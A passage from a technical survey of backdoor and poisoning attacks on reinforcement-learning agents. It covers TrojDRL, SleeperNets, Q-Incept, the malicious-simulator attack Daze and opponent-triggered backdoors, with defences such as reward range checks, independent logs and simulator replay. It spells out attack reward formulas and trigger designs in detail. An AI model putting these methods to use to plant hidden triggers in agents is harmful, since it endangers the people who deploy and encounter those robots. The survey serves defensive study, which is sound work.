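Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove both restrictions by using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the outcome. At each update, training caps the influence of the data and adds random noise. The team repeats this to get 50 policies. For any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most r records, and any set S of possible policies, the training procedure M then satisfies:

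Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + κ

More noise makes ε smaller, and a larger r makes it larger. κ is a small allowance for exceptions. This leads to two guarantees, which the experiments estimate with 99.9% confidence.

The first guarantee is a lower bound on return. If returns lie between 0 and b, and J is the average return after training on clean data, the average after poisoning is at least e^(−ε)(J − bκ). With J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.001, that is about 48.5. The main results use a tighter version of this formula. On the Atari game Freeway, the guaranteed return stays above half the original with up to 7.17% of trajectories altered, or about 70 of 976. On Breakout the limit is 2.05%, or about 75 of 3,648. Liu and colleagues give 0.008% for *COPA* on Freeway, which would be less than one trajectory in this dataset, so they presumably took that figure from a larger dataset.

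The second guarantee concerns single actions. The 50 policies vote, and if the winning action is far enough ahead, changing r records could not have made another action win. The limits are much lower than for the first guarantee. With DQN and the most noise, the guarantee held for up to 160 altered transitions out of 2 million in the average Freeway state, and about 18 in the average Breakout state. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data would alter 200,000 transitions.

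Only the action guarantee clearly covers triggered inputs. The return guarantee applies to the normal environment, where a backdoored agent also does well, so a good bound is not evidence that the policy has no backdoor. The action guarantee holds for any state the agent meets, including one with a trigger in it. Suppose the robot sees a sticker and 48 of the 50 policies vote to go forward. If that margin is enough to tolerate 100 altered records and the attacker altered no more than 100, training on clean data would have led to the same action. The team can check the vote on each input as it arrives without knowing the trigger. But an unfamiliar trigger may well split the vote, and then the guarantee offers no protection.

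At the highest settings, the noise also lowered DQN's average score from 20.1 to 16.0 on Freeway and from 385.4 to 268.4 on Breakout.

In practice the defence may do better than its guarantees. Liu and colleagues attacked their own agents on Half-Cheetah by randomising or reversing the rewards in 10% or 20% of trajectories. The lowest average return was 60.97, while the guarantee for that case was 23.17. None of these attacks used a trigger, so the experiments don't show how well the training would resist a backdoor like *BAFFLE*'s.

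## Protecting rewards and observations while training runs

The parcel-robot team trains in a simulator, which generates most of the data during the run, so nobody can screen that data beforehand. Each observation and reward passes from the environment to the agent, then into a buffer and then into a policy update. An attacker with access to the training machine can change either one anywhere along that route.

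### Tampering during or after an episode

An inner-loop attacker sits between the environment and the agent. At each step, the attacker sees the new state and must immediately decide whether to add the trigger. The agent acts on what it observes, and the attacker then sets the reward. Some attackers also replace the agent's action before the environment carries it out.

An outer-loop attacker waits until the episode is over, reads the whole record and alters parts of it before the next update. The attacker knows which rewards followed each step and can use them to estimate the value of each state. The trigger exists only in the altered record, so the episode itself runs normally and an engineer watching a video of it would see nothing odd.

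In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues argue that inner-loop and outer-loop attacks need the same level of access. They concede that taking over a training server sounds like a strong assumption, but say such breaches are common, citing 5,175 in Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches. That figure doesn't show how many of the breached machines were being used for training. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues say that outer-loop attacks often need malware that can reach the training machine's working memory, while a malicious simulator can carry out an inner-loop attack by itself. This later account seems more accurate, since the buffer is normally inside the victim's own training process.

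### Fixed rewards in triggered states

TrojDRL, the attack by Kiourti and colleagues, is the starting point for this line of work. In every triggered state it replaces the reward with a fixed value:

r = +c if the agent takes the target action, −c otherwise

The original experiments used c = 1. The penalty matters as much as the bonus because actor-critic training reinforces an action only if it turns out better than the critic predicted. If every triggered step earned +1 regardless of the action, the critic would soon predict +1, and no action would do better than predicted. If half the triggered steps earn +1 and half earn −1, the critic predicts about 0, and the target action beats that by 1 (leaving later rewards aside). The stronger version of the attack guarantees this mix by forcing the target action in half of the triggered steps and a different action in the other half. In the original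 tests, agents trained this way took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

TrojDRL adds the trigger at regular intervals, regardless of the agent's state. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead targets the states where the target action would do the most damage, and needed to alter only 0.003% of training steps. To find these states, the attacker first trains a separate Q-network on the victim's task. In the corridor, turning left lowers the agent's return by 30 at C and by only 1.62 at A, so the attacker would alter steps at C.

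This attack alters fewer steps but requires more knowledge. The attacker needs the victim's full environment to train the Q-network and gradients from the agent's own policy to optimise the trigger. The parcel-robot team's simulator is public but its reward function isn't, so an outsider could reproduce only part of what the attack needs.

### Two tasks in which fixed rewards fail

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues use two very small decision problems to prove that no fixed c works for every task.

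In one of them, the target action ends the episode. The other action leads to a state called Survive, which gives a reward of c at every step from then on. With c = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and the trigger appearing at the start, the target action earns +1 and nothing more. The other action earns the penalty of −1, followed by 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, for a total of 98, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. The attack would work on this particular task if the attacker raised c enough while Survive still gave 1. But in the proof, the reward in Survive can be as large as c, so for any value the attacker chooses in advance, there is a task on which the attack fails. In the published proof, the attack fails when the discount factor is above 0.5. Discounting the first reward in Survive once, as the usual definition of return requires, raises that threshold to two thirds, which makes no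 difference at practical values such as 0.99.

The other problem shows damage to ordinary behaviour. An agent can reach a finish line worth c by a fast route or by a slow one with an extra state on the way. Without tampering and with c = 1, the fast route is worth 0.99² = 0.980 and the slow one 0.99³ = 0.970. Now suppose the trigger appears in 5% of states and the agent has learned to collect +1 whenever it does. Each state along the way is then worth an extra 0.05 on average:

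- Fast: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² = 1.030
- Slow: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × 0.05 + 0.99³ = 1.069

The agent now takes the slow route even when there is no trigger, and its owner may notice. At lower poisoning rates, this effect requires a larger bonus. With 0.5% of states triggered, the slow route earns more only if c is more than twice the reward for finishing. Bonuses that large do occur in practice. In a simulated motorway merge, where a whole episode earns only about 15, Rathbun and colleagues had to set c to 30 or 40 before TrojDRL had much effect.

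### How SleeperNets calculates its rewards

SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack that adapts each false reward to the state. Rathbun and colleagues start by writing down the tampered task as a decision problem in its own right. It contains all the ordinary states plus a triggered copy of each one. At every step the agent lands in the triggered copy with probability β, the poisoning rate, and in the ordinary state otherwise. Apart from that, the world works as before. Write s′ for the next state, s̃′ for its triggered copy and V for the value of a state under the agent's current policy in this tampered task. The rewards are:

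- From an ordinary state to an ordinary state: r, unchanged.
- From an ordinary state to a triggered one: r − γV(s̃′) + γV(s′).
- From a triggered state: 1 − γV(next state) for the target action, and 0 − γV(next state) for any other action.

Under the last rule, the false reward subtracts whatever the agent can expect to earn later, so each action in a triggered state is worth either 1 or 0. The middle rule adjusts the reward for the step before by subtracting the value of the triggered state and adding the value that the ordinary state would have had, so the trigger doesn't make earlier decisions worse.

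Suppose that in one update, with γ = 0.99, the agent is in a state the attacker has chosen to poison. The next state is worth 20, and the real rewards for this step and the previous one are both 0, so the current state is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The agent takes the target action, as it now always does when triggered.

1. The attacker adds the trigger to the recorded state and changes its reward from 0 to 1 − 19.8 = −18.8. Together with the 19.8 still to come, the step is worth exactly 1. Any other action would have been worth 0.
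2. The attacker changes the preceding reward from 0 to 0 − 0.99 × 1 + 0.99 × 19.8 = 18.6. Before the tampering, the preceding step was worth 0.99 × 19.8 = 19.6. Afterwards it is worth 18.6 + 0.99 × 1 = 19.6, the same as before.

The paper's pseudocode subtracts the altered reward of −18.8, whereas the formula subtracts the triggered state's value of 1. Following the pseudocode literally would make the preceding reward 38.2 and double the value of that step, so the difference is probably a notation error.

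The cancellation leads to two theorems. In a triggered state, the future terms drop out and V(s̃) equals π(a⁺ | s̃), the probability of the target action. The first theorem is therefore that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. For ordinary states, Rathbun and colleagues show that values in the tampered task and the real task are equal. Any gap between them would equal γ times an average of the gaps in later states, and since γ is below 1, every gap must be zero. The second theorem is that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the tampered task if and only if it is optimal in the real task. A training algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the tampered task would therefore install the backdoor and also solve the real task optimally.

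The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. The second assumption fails if the patch hides the ball and makes two different frames look the same. The proofs also assume that the attacker knows V exactly and that training reaches an optimal policy. In practice, the attacker estimates V by adding up the discounted rewards in the rest of the recorded episode. Rathbun and colleagues also replace the 1 and 0 with +c and −c, and multiply the future value they cancel by a factor α between 0 and 1.

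### What SleeperNets achieved

The experiments compared SleeperNets with the weaker version of TrojDRL, which doesn't change actions, and with a version of BadRL that uses a hand-made trigger. All the agents used PPO. The table gives the attack success rate and the largest share of observations that each attacker could alter.

| Task | Poisoning limit | TrojDRL | BadRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
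| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |

BadRL's 0.2% on Highway Merge is due to the attack targeting only highly damaging states. Few states there qualify, so it rarely used its budget. TrojDRL's 73% on Car Racing came with a clean return of only 26.6%, so an owner would probably discard the agent. SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of the clean return on every task.

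However, these are the best results from several settings, two for each of the two older attacks and six for SleeperNets. On Safety Car, SleeperNets' clean return ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% across its six settings and varied widely between training runs, so an attacker who had to choose settings in advance could do noticeably worse.

Cancelling future returns also matters much more on some tasks than on others. On Car Racing, SleeperNets succeeded only about 23% of the time with α = 0, which leaves future returns in place, and 97% to 100% of the time with α = 1. On Breakout, it succeeded 100% of the time with any α. Rathbun and colleagues say the two Atari games were very easy to poison, which is a reason to discount the many attack papers that test on little else.

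The attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the success rate reaches 100% and resume if it falls. This lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on the trading task, but the attacker has to test the policy throughout the run.

Some of the triggers would be hard to show to a deployed agent. For Safety Car, the trigger was a distance-sensor reading that showed four vases around the vehicle, in an environment that contains only one. For the trading agent, it was an extra data field set to 1, which an outside trader cannot set. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for physical robots, where an attacker can usually manipulate only some of the inputs that the policy combines.

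### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

In the worked example, the log would contain 18.6 followed by −18.8 in a task where the surrounding rewards are 0. Rathbun and colleagues name the unbounded size of these false rewards as the main limitation of SleeperNets. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) reports that on Q*bert, where real rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as +6 and as low as −5. A one-line rule that flags any reward outside the task's range would catch these values without false alarms. Many training set-ups also clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the false values.

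An attacker who keeps rewards within the allowed range can't always make the target action the most valuable one, whatever rule they use to set the rewards. Suppose the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the other action is worth 99. If rewards can't exceed 1, the attacker can make the target action worth at most 1. The stronger version of TrojDRL forces the agent to take the target action more often, but this doesn't change the action's value.

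The Q-Incept attack solves this by falsifying the recorded action. It picks a step where the agent did something good, adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action, but keeps the good outcome. In the example, the target action now appears to earn 1 and then the 99 that actually followed the other action, for a total of 100. A data supplier could forge the corridor cart's records in the same way, but Q-Incept does it during a live training run. The online agent can't discover the forgery by trying the target action in a triggered state, because no such state occurs in the environment during training.

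The attacker trains a separate DQN on the agent's experience and scores how much better or worse each action was than the agent's typical one. The attacker is most likely to choose steps with extreme scores. If the action was better than usual, the attacker relabels it as the target action. If it was worse, the attacker adds the trigger and leaves the action unchanged, which teaches the agent that taking a non-target action when the trigger is present leads to bad outcomes. The attacker sets the reward to the highest seen so far for the target action and the lowest seen so far for any other action, then adjusts the preceding reward to compensate as far as the reward range allows. For the idealised version of the attack, Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees as for SleeperNets, but with bounded rewards.

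They then tested all three attacks, keeping every false reward within the range seen in training. CAGE-2 simulates a computer network that the agent defends.

| Task | Poisoning rate | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
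| CAGE-2 | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |

Q-Incept's success depends mostly on relabelling. Without it, the attack's success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Highway Merge was the most resistant task, even with one step in ten poisoned. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that this is partly because its rewards are always positive, which leaves no way to punish disobedience, and because an episode ends as soon as the car crashes. They suggest that the design of a task might limit backdoors, but haven't developed this into a defence.

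SpecDRL, from *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), refines three parts of an outer-loop attack. It hides the trigger in the directions of the state space to which the policy is least sensitive, so the altered observation stands out less. It chooses which steps to poison by their temporal-difference error and the sum of future rewards. Its false rewards keep the value estimates consistent with the Bellman equation to within a small tolerance ε, which also limits how far the overall return can drift. Across 12 Atari games, the attack came close to 100% success and preserved normal performance. Limiting the drift in return doesn't guarantee that each reward stays within its natural range, so a range check might catch this attack even though it would miss Q-Incept.

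### One attack, one game, 26.9% or 98.5%

Vyas and colleagues found a 26.9% success rate for TrojDRL on Breakout, far below the 98.5% that Rathbun and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on simulators. The table lists the other published figures for the same attack and game.

| Source | Trigger | Target action | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | 3×3 patch, one frame | one fixed action | 0.025% | 99–100% |
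| *SleeperNets*, c = 1 | 6×6 checkerboard, four frames | move right | 0.03% | 98.5% |
| *SleeperNets*, c = 5 | 6×6 checkerboard, four frames | move right | 0.03% | 99.8% |
| *Adversarial Inception* | 6×6 checkerboard | do nothing | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| *Beware Untrusted Simulators* | 6×6 checkerboard | do nothing | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| Vyas and colleagues | not stated | not stated | not stated | 26.9% |

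The trigger, target action and poisoning rate vary considerably across the first five rows, but the results barely change, so ordinary differences in these settings are unlikely to explain the last row. An agent choosing at random among Breakout's four actions would pick the target 25% of the time, so 26.9% is close to chance. Yet the trigger clearly affected these agents, because their return fell by 53% when it appeared.

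Vyas and colleagues may have tested the untargeted version of TrojDRL, which teaches the agent to act at random and would produce both numbers. Or they may have measured how often the agent took the target action across all steps, including those without the trigger. If an agent always obeyed the trigger and otherwise took the target action a quarter of the time, an overall rate of 26.9% would mean that the trigger was visible in only about one step in forty. Neither explanation fits the rest of their results, since they report 98.9% for the same attack on Pong and 100% on Beam Rider. Perhaps the backdoor formed properly in some games and only partly in others, but nobody can tell without knowing the trigger and target action.

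The 98.5% also needs some care, because the 2026 paper's table may have carried it over from older results. According to that paper's appendix, its TrojDRL runs used forced actions, c = 5 and a target action of doing nothing. But the first *SleeperNets* row has the same 98.5%, with the same standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, for an attack with no forced actions, c = 1 and a different target. The Q*bert figures, 88.2% and 6.3 points, match as well, and two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

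Someone choosing a defence should therefore compare attacks only within a single table.

### Isolating the training machine

Both *SleeperNets* and *Adversarial Inception* recommend isolating the systems that train agents. For the parcel-robot team, this would mean servers that run nothing else, few accounts that can log in, and no internet connection during a run. An intruder who can't reach the training process can't edit its buffer, whatever reward rule the attack uses.

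Isolation doesn't protect against anything the team installs itself. TrojanentRL produces false rewards from inside the training library, and Daze, a simulator-based attack, doesn't need access to rewards. Isolation also doesn't protect against whoever operates the servers, so a team that rents machines loses part of the protection unless it trusts the provider.

### Checking the range of rewards

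Before training, the team can work out the lowest and highest possible rewards from its reward function, then have the training program flag any reward outside that range. The team shouldn't derive the limits from logged data, because an attacker who was there from the start would have influenced them. This check would catch SleeperNets on most tasks and TrojDRL whenever c is large.

A range check would miss Q-Incept, which is designed to keep its rewards in range. It would also miss TrojDRL with c = 1 in a game like Pong, where +1 and −1 are both normal scores. It can miss SleeperNets too if the natural range is wide. In the corridor, rewards run from −20 to +10. If the attacker poisons a step in which the cart drives forward from B, the false reward is 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9, which is in range even though no move in the corridor earns it. Where a task has only a few possible rewards, checking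 against a list of them is much stricter than checking only the minimum and maximum.

Clipping rewards to their normal range is even simpler and can ruin an attack, as the Frogger and Pacman results show. However, it made no difference on Breakout, and SleeperNets still succeeded 87% of the time on Safety Car. Many set-ups clip rewards as they leave the environment, but an outer-loop attacker edits the buffer after that, so the team should clip or check rewards again just before the update.

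### Comparing the buffer with an independent log

A stronger check is to record what the environment produced and compare it with what the update received. The environment, or a small program next to it, sends each observation, action and reward to a separate machine. That machine recalculates the reward from the simulator's state and compares it with the value in the buffer. Camera images alone may not be enough to recalculate the reward, so the log should include positions, speeds and collisions.

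Recalculating rewards would expose both rewards that SleeperNets alters for each step it poisons, however wide the normal range is. The team should check every reward rather than a sample. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, a million steps contain ten triggered states and about twenty false rewards. A random check of 1% of the steps would have only an 18% chance of finding any of the false rewards.

Q-Incept is harder to catch by comparing rewards with the log. In a game where most steps earn 0 and rewards range from 0 to 1, a poisoned step with a non-target action gets the lowest reward, which is the 0 it already had. Only the relabelled steps, whose rewards jump to 1, would disagree with the log. Since most of the attack's effect comes from the relabelling, an attacker might succeed without changing any rewards.

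The log should therefore cover actions and observations too. Q-Incept changes the action after the environment has carried out a different one, so the two records can't match. Every outer-loop attack described here also has to write the trigger into an observation after the environment has produced it. If the log includes a hash of each observation, even a trigger as faint as SpecDRL's would show up as a mismatch. The papers on SleeperNets and Q-Incept don't test such a comparison. Training software often resizes images and stacks frames, so the team would have to take the hash after those steps or repeat them on the second machine.

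The comparison can reveal tampering only if the log holds untampered observations and rewards. If an inner-loop attacker changes them before they reach the logging program, or if the simulator draws the trigger itself, the two records will match. Recalculating the rewards still helps against the inner-loop attacker, as long as the simulator's state reaches the second machine unaltered. It does not detect Daze, because every reward in that attack is correct for what the simulator actually did.

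## Vetting simulators and training partners

Daze, the attack from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, relies only on the agent's observations and the actions that take effect, both of which a simulator controls. The attacker builds and releases a simulator with the attack hidden in it, then takes no part in anyone's training. The attack must also work on tasks the attacker doesn't know about, because one team may use the simulator to train a parcel robot and another to train a robot arm.

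Rathbun and colleagues therefore needed a punishment that would work on any task, and they chose random movement. An agent gets less reward on nearly every task worth training for if something else picks its actions at random.

### Why obeying the trigger pays

At each step the simulator adds the trigger to the observation with probability β, the poisoning rate. What happens next depends on the agent's response:

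- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator carries on as if the trigger had never appeared. The agent makes its real move from the ordinary state.
- If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choice and carries out a random action. The agent is now "dazed": its observations carry a second mark, such as added noise, and the simulator keeps replacing its actions with random ones for a while.

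When the agent responds to the trigger with the target action, the simulator discards the action. In the corridor, a cart that turns left at the yellow sticker therefore doesn't fall down the stairwell during training. The cart learns that turning left at a sticker is safe, although in a real corridor the same turn would send it down the stairs.

Write s for an ordinary state and s̃ for the same state with the trigger. The values of the agent's choices in s̃ are:

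- Target action: Q(s̃, a⁺) = V(s)
- Any other action: Q(s̃, a) = the average, over random actions a′, of r(s, a′) + γV(next state)

Suppose the cart is at C, sees the sticker and tries to drive forward. The simulator instead picks one of the four actions at random. Forward is worth 10, back is worth 6.2, bumping into the wall on the right is worth 8 and left is worth −20, so the average is 1.05. If the simulator picks two random actions in a row, the average falls to about −1.4. Choosing left at the sticker is worth the full 10, because the cart then drives forward as usual.

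Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about any policy that is optimal in this altered world. The first is that the policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present. The second is that it is also optimal on the original task when the trigger is absent. The second follows easily from the first, because an agent that always takes the target action when triggered is never dazed, so the rest of its world is the same as in an unaltered simulator.

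The proofs assume that choosing actions at random is never part of an optimal policy in any state. Taken literally, this excludes many ordinary tasks, such as those where an agent has two equally short routes to its goal, or Pong, where the next move hardly matters while the ball is flying away. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such tasks as long as the agent might later reach a state where random actions do harm. A daze lasting several steps makes that likely. The experiments support this argument, although none of the test tasks was shown to satisfy the assumption.

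### The simulator wrapper

In practice, Daze is a thin layer of code around a benign simulator. The layer tracks whether it has just shown the trigger and how many dazed steps remain, but it does not change the simulator's physics.

After an obedient response, the theory requires the simulator to carry out the action that the agent would have chosen without the trigger, but the simulator can't observe what that action would be. The wrapper instead does nothing for one step, returning the same state with the trigger removed so that the agent chooses again. In the corridor, this pause adds the usual −1 reward for a move and delays the +10, so obeying at C is worth 8 instead of 10, which is still far better than a daze.

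The wrapper also scales the punishment with the size of the error. The number of random steps is the distance between the agent's action and the target, multiplied by a constant k and rounded up. Most of the experiments used k = 8. In an Atari game, any wrong action leads to eight random steps. A robot's motor commands run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 2, which results in sixteen random steps, while a near miss results in one or two. The agent can therefore find the target gradually.

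The length of the punishment, k, matters more than how often the trigger appears. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the attack's success rate never exceeded about 40% with k = 1, even when the trigger appeared in 2% of steps. With k = 16, triggers in 0.25% of steps were enough to reach 95%. But combining k = 16 with triggers in 2% of steps reduced the clean return to 1,408, compared with 2,085 for an untouched agent.

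### Results in simulation

The table shows PPO agents trained with a poisoning rate of 1%. The first three tasks come from MuJoCo, and the last two are simulated versions of robot tasks that the team later ran on hardware. Both TrojDRL and SleeperNets could read and change rewards.

| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Clean return with Daze | Return of untouched agent |
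|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

Success here means that every motor command came within 0.2 of its target. Hopper has three motors, so a uniformly random action would pass only about once in a thousand tries.

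The weak results for the other two attacks are less informative. Both were designed for tasks with a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous control, so a better adaptation might close some of the gap. On Atari, where neither needed adapting, the results are much closer. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze reached 97.6% on Breakout and between 99.3% and 99.9% on Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman. SleeperNets scored 100% on all four, and Daze came close to that without any access to rewards.

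The poisoning rate understates how much Daze interferes with training because it leaves out the dazed steps. These made up another 2.0% of all steps on Half-Cheetah and 2.3% on Intersection, so the simulator tampered with about 3% of training steps in both cases. On Atari, dazed steps added at most 0.23%.

The attacker doesn't need to know which training algorithm the victim will use. With TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, Daze's success on the three MuJoCo tasks rose to between 99.5% and 100%. Its results with DQN were less consistent. At a rate of 0.3%, it reached 96.5% success on Q*bert but only 74.1% on Breakout, with wide variation between runs. Raising the rate to 1% increased success on Breakout to 90.1%.

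In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was a number appended to the agent's state, which nobody could show to a real robot. The hardware tests dealt with this problem.

### A foam cross and two robots

The Intersection task used two TurtleBots, wheeled robots about the size of a robot vacuum cleaner. One had to wait for the other to clear a crossing before driving through. In the Waiter task, a Fetch robot carried a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Policies for both tasks learned from depth-camera images in the PyBullet simulator, and the same policies then ran on the real robots.

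The trigger was a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera. In the laboratory, the team cut one out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. During training, the simulator slightly varied the object's position, size and brightness so that the agent would recognise an imperfect copy.

The TurtleBot behaved well without the foam cross, even waiting several seconds when the other robot paused and turned. In one video, it began to stop, but when the cross came into view, it drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

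These tests show that a backdoor learned in simulation can survive the noise of a physical sensor, but not how reliably. The success rates in the table come from simulation, and for the real robots Rathbun and colleagues give only videos and the speeds recorded in two runs of each task. They also built the real rooms to match the simulated ones closely, with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. A busy pavement would be a harder test for both the trigger and the robot's ordinary driving.

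### Hiding among random disturbances

An engineer who watched enough training footage would notice odd shapes in the camera image and a robot that sometimes did not follow its commands, but might not find either suspicious. Simulators never match reality exactly, so engineers vary lighting, textures, friction and sensor noise during training, a practice called domain randomisation. Some also disturb the agent's actions so that it learns to recover from slipping wheels and weak motors.

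Every part of Daze could be mistaken for a legitimate simulator feature. The depth camera on the real robots sometimes returned zeros for part of the image when it faced a bright object, so a simulator might reasonably imitate that fault. A triggered image could pass as another such fault, a dazed image as sensor noise, and the random actions as a robustness exercise. Large projects also run hundreds or thousands of simulated robots at once, so nobody watches any one of them closely.

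Rathbun and colleagues conjecture that a well-hidden version could be nearly undetectable, but they leave the details to future work. One weakness of the disguise is that Daze must make the disturbance depend on the agent's action, whereas genuine randomisation disturbs the agent regardless of what it has just done. Without that dependence, the agent would not learn to do what the attacker wants.

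### Checking the simulator

Rathbun and colleagues tested no defences against Daze. Their immediate advice is to use a simulator whose source code the team can read, and they admit that reading it isn't infallible.

The wrapper has to compare the incoming action with a stored target before deciding whether to carry it out, so a reviewer can look for that comparison, which domain randomisation doesn't need. But a skilled attacker could scatter the logic across several files or bury it in a compiled part of the physics engine. Published source code can also differ from what a package installs, as the XZ Utils case showed, so the parcel-robot team should build the simulator from the source code it has reviewed.

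Another check is to replay single steps in a second, unrelated simulator. The team logs each state and action, loads the state into the second simulator, applies the same action and compares the results. This exposes a Daze simulator whether or not the agent obeys. If the agent disobeys, the robot moves according to some other action, and if it obeys, the robot doesn't move at all for one step, which is abnormal in mid-stride.

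The team would need to replay only a small sample of steps. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 steps has a 99% chance of including at least one triggered step. At 0.3%, the team would need about 1,500 steps for the same chance.

Tampering is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement between simulators. Physics engines handle contact and friction differently, and small errors grow quickly, so the team should compare single steps rather than whole episodes. It also needs the positions and speeds behind each camera image. If the simulator adds its own random disturbances to actions, many untampered steps won't match. The team could then check whether the mismatches depend on the action the agent chose.

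A simpler defence is for the team to switch off the simulator's built-in randomisation and write its own. Any disturbance that remains in the simulator is then hard to explain. An attacker might make Daze stay inactive whenever the built-in randomisation is off, but then the team would train its robot without the backdoor.

Nobody appears to have tested either replay or separate randomisation against Daze. Splitting training between two simulators would halve the poisoning rate, but this would probably help less than it seems, because on Hopper the attack worked about as well at 0.25% as at 1% when the punishment was long enough.

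### An opponent's moves as the trigger

A training environment often contains other agents, such as the cyclists and pedestrians in the parcel robot's simulator. The robot observes their behaviour, so an attacker can use that behaviour as a trigger without altering an image.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a backdoor triggered by an opponent's actions in four contests between simulated bodies, including a race past an opponent and a form of sumo. When the victim saw its opponent stand still for a short time, it was supposed to lose.

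An attacker can't keep the trigger on display for a whole match without looking odd, so the victim has to remember it. The attack therefore targets policies built on an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory. That memory fades, which means the victim has to lose quickly. Doing nothing is often too slow, and in the race a motionless victim may even block its opponent's path. Wang and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to fail as fast as possible by maximising

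Σ γᵗ (c − rₜ)

where rₜ is the normal reward and c is a negative constant. Subtracting the reward teaches the agent to lose, and the constant penalises every extra step it takes to do so. The resulting policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a simple program that used the failing policy after the trigger and a winning policy the rest of the time. Anyone inspecting the program would notice the switch, so they recorded its matches and trained an LSTM to copy its play, which produced a single network with both behaviours and no visible switch.

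The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest drop was in the race between humanoids, where wins fell from 47.1% to 9.9%. Losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most matches ended in a tie. This contradicts the paper's statement that the trigger raised the failure rate. The comparison also lacks a control. The baseline matches were between two normal agents, so they don't show how a clean agent performs against an opponent that stands still.

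The opponent's moves trigger the backdoor, but the attacker can plant it only if the user hires the attacker to train the policy or downloads a policy the attacker has already trained.

### An opponent that pays for obedience

In the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB), a supplied opponent both plants the backdoor and triggers it. Liu and colleagues describe a developer who downloads trained agents for a new agent to practise against. One of the downloaded agents is malicious. It makes only legal moves, and its supplier never sees the new agent's weights or rewards.

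The opponent runs a small state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of modes. SCAB has four. In outline, the opponent goes through them like this:

1. It plays to win, like any competent opponent.
2. From time to time it performs the trigger, usually by doing nothing for four steps in a row.
3. It checks whether the victim responds with the target action.
4. If so, it switches to a policy trained to lose, and the victim collects the points. If not, it goes back to playing normally.

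The losing policy takes the place of a false reward. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can reward the victim by playing badly, and its own running score shows how much reward it has given. The victim's training algorithm, working as designed, then makes the action that preceded the points more likely. A malicious cyclist in the parcel robot's simulator could do something similar by stopping briefly, then clearing the path only if the robot swerved left.

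The opponent also needs to identify the victim's actions, but it can observe only their results on screen. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an action detector, a separate network that infers the victim's action from what the opponent observes. Without it, the opponent would sometimes reward the wrong action and make the training less effective.

Every observation, action and reward in the training buffer is genuine, so comparing the buffer with an independent log would reveal no discrepancies. Replaying steps in a second simulator wouldn't reveal any either, because the physics is accurate.

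SCAB corrupted 3% of the training data, triggered the target action more than 90% of the time and cut the victim's return by 80%. That success rate is the highest the attack reached, so it may do worse on other tasks.

The victim's network and the game probably both affect how well the attack works. A network with memory should recognise four steps of inaction more easily. The Atari game Boxing gives a point for every punch that lands, whereas in Pong the ball first has to travel past the paddle, so the victim has more trouble connecting the point with the action that earned it. A team training a memoryless policy on a task with delayed rewards may therefore be safer from SCAB than the headline results suggest, but it can't rely on that. Liu and colleagues also describe a cooperative version, which extends the threat to partners that share the agent's goal.

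### Checking supplied opponents

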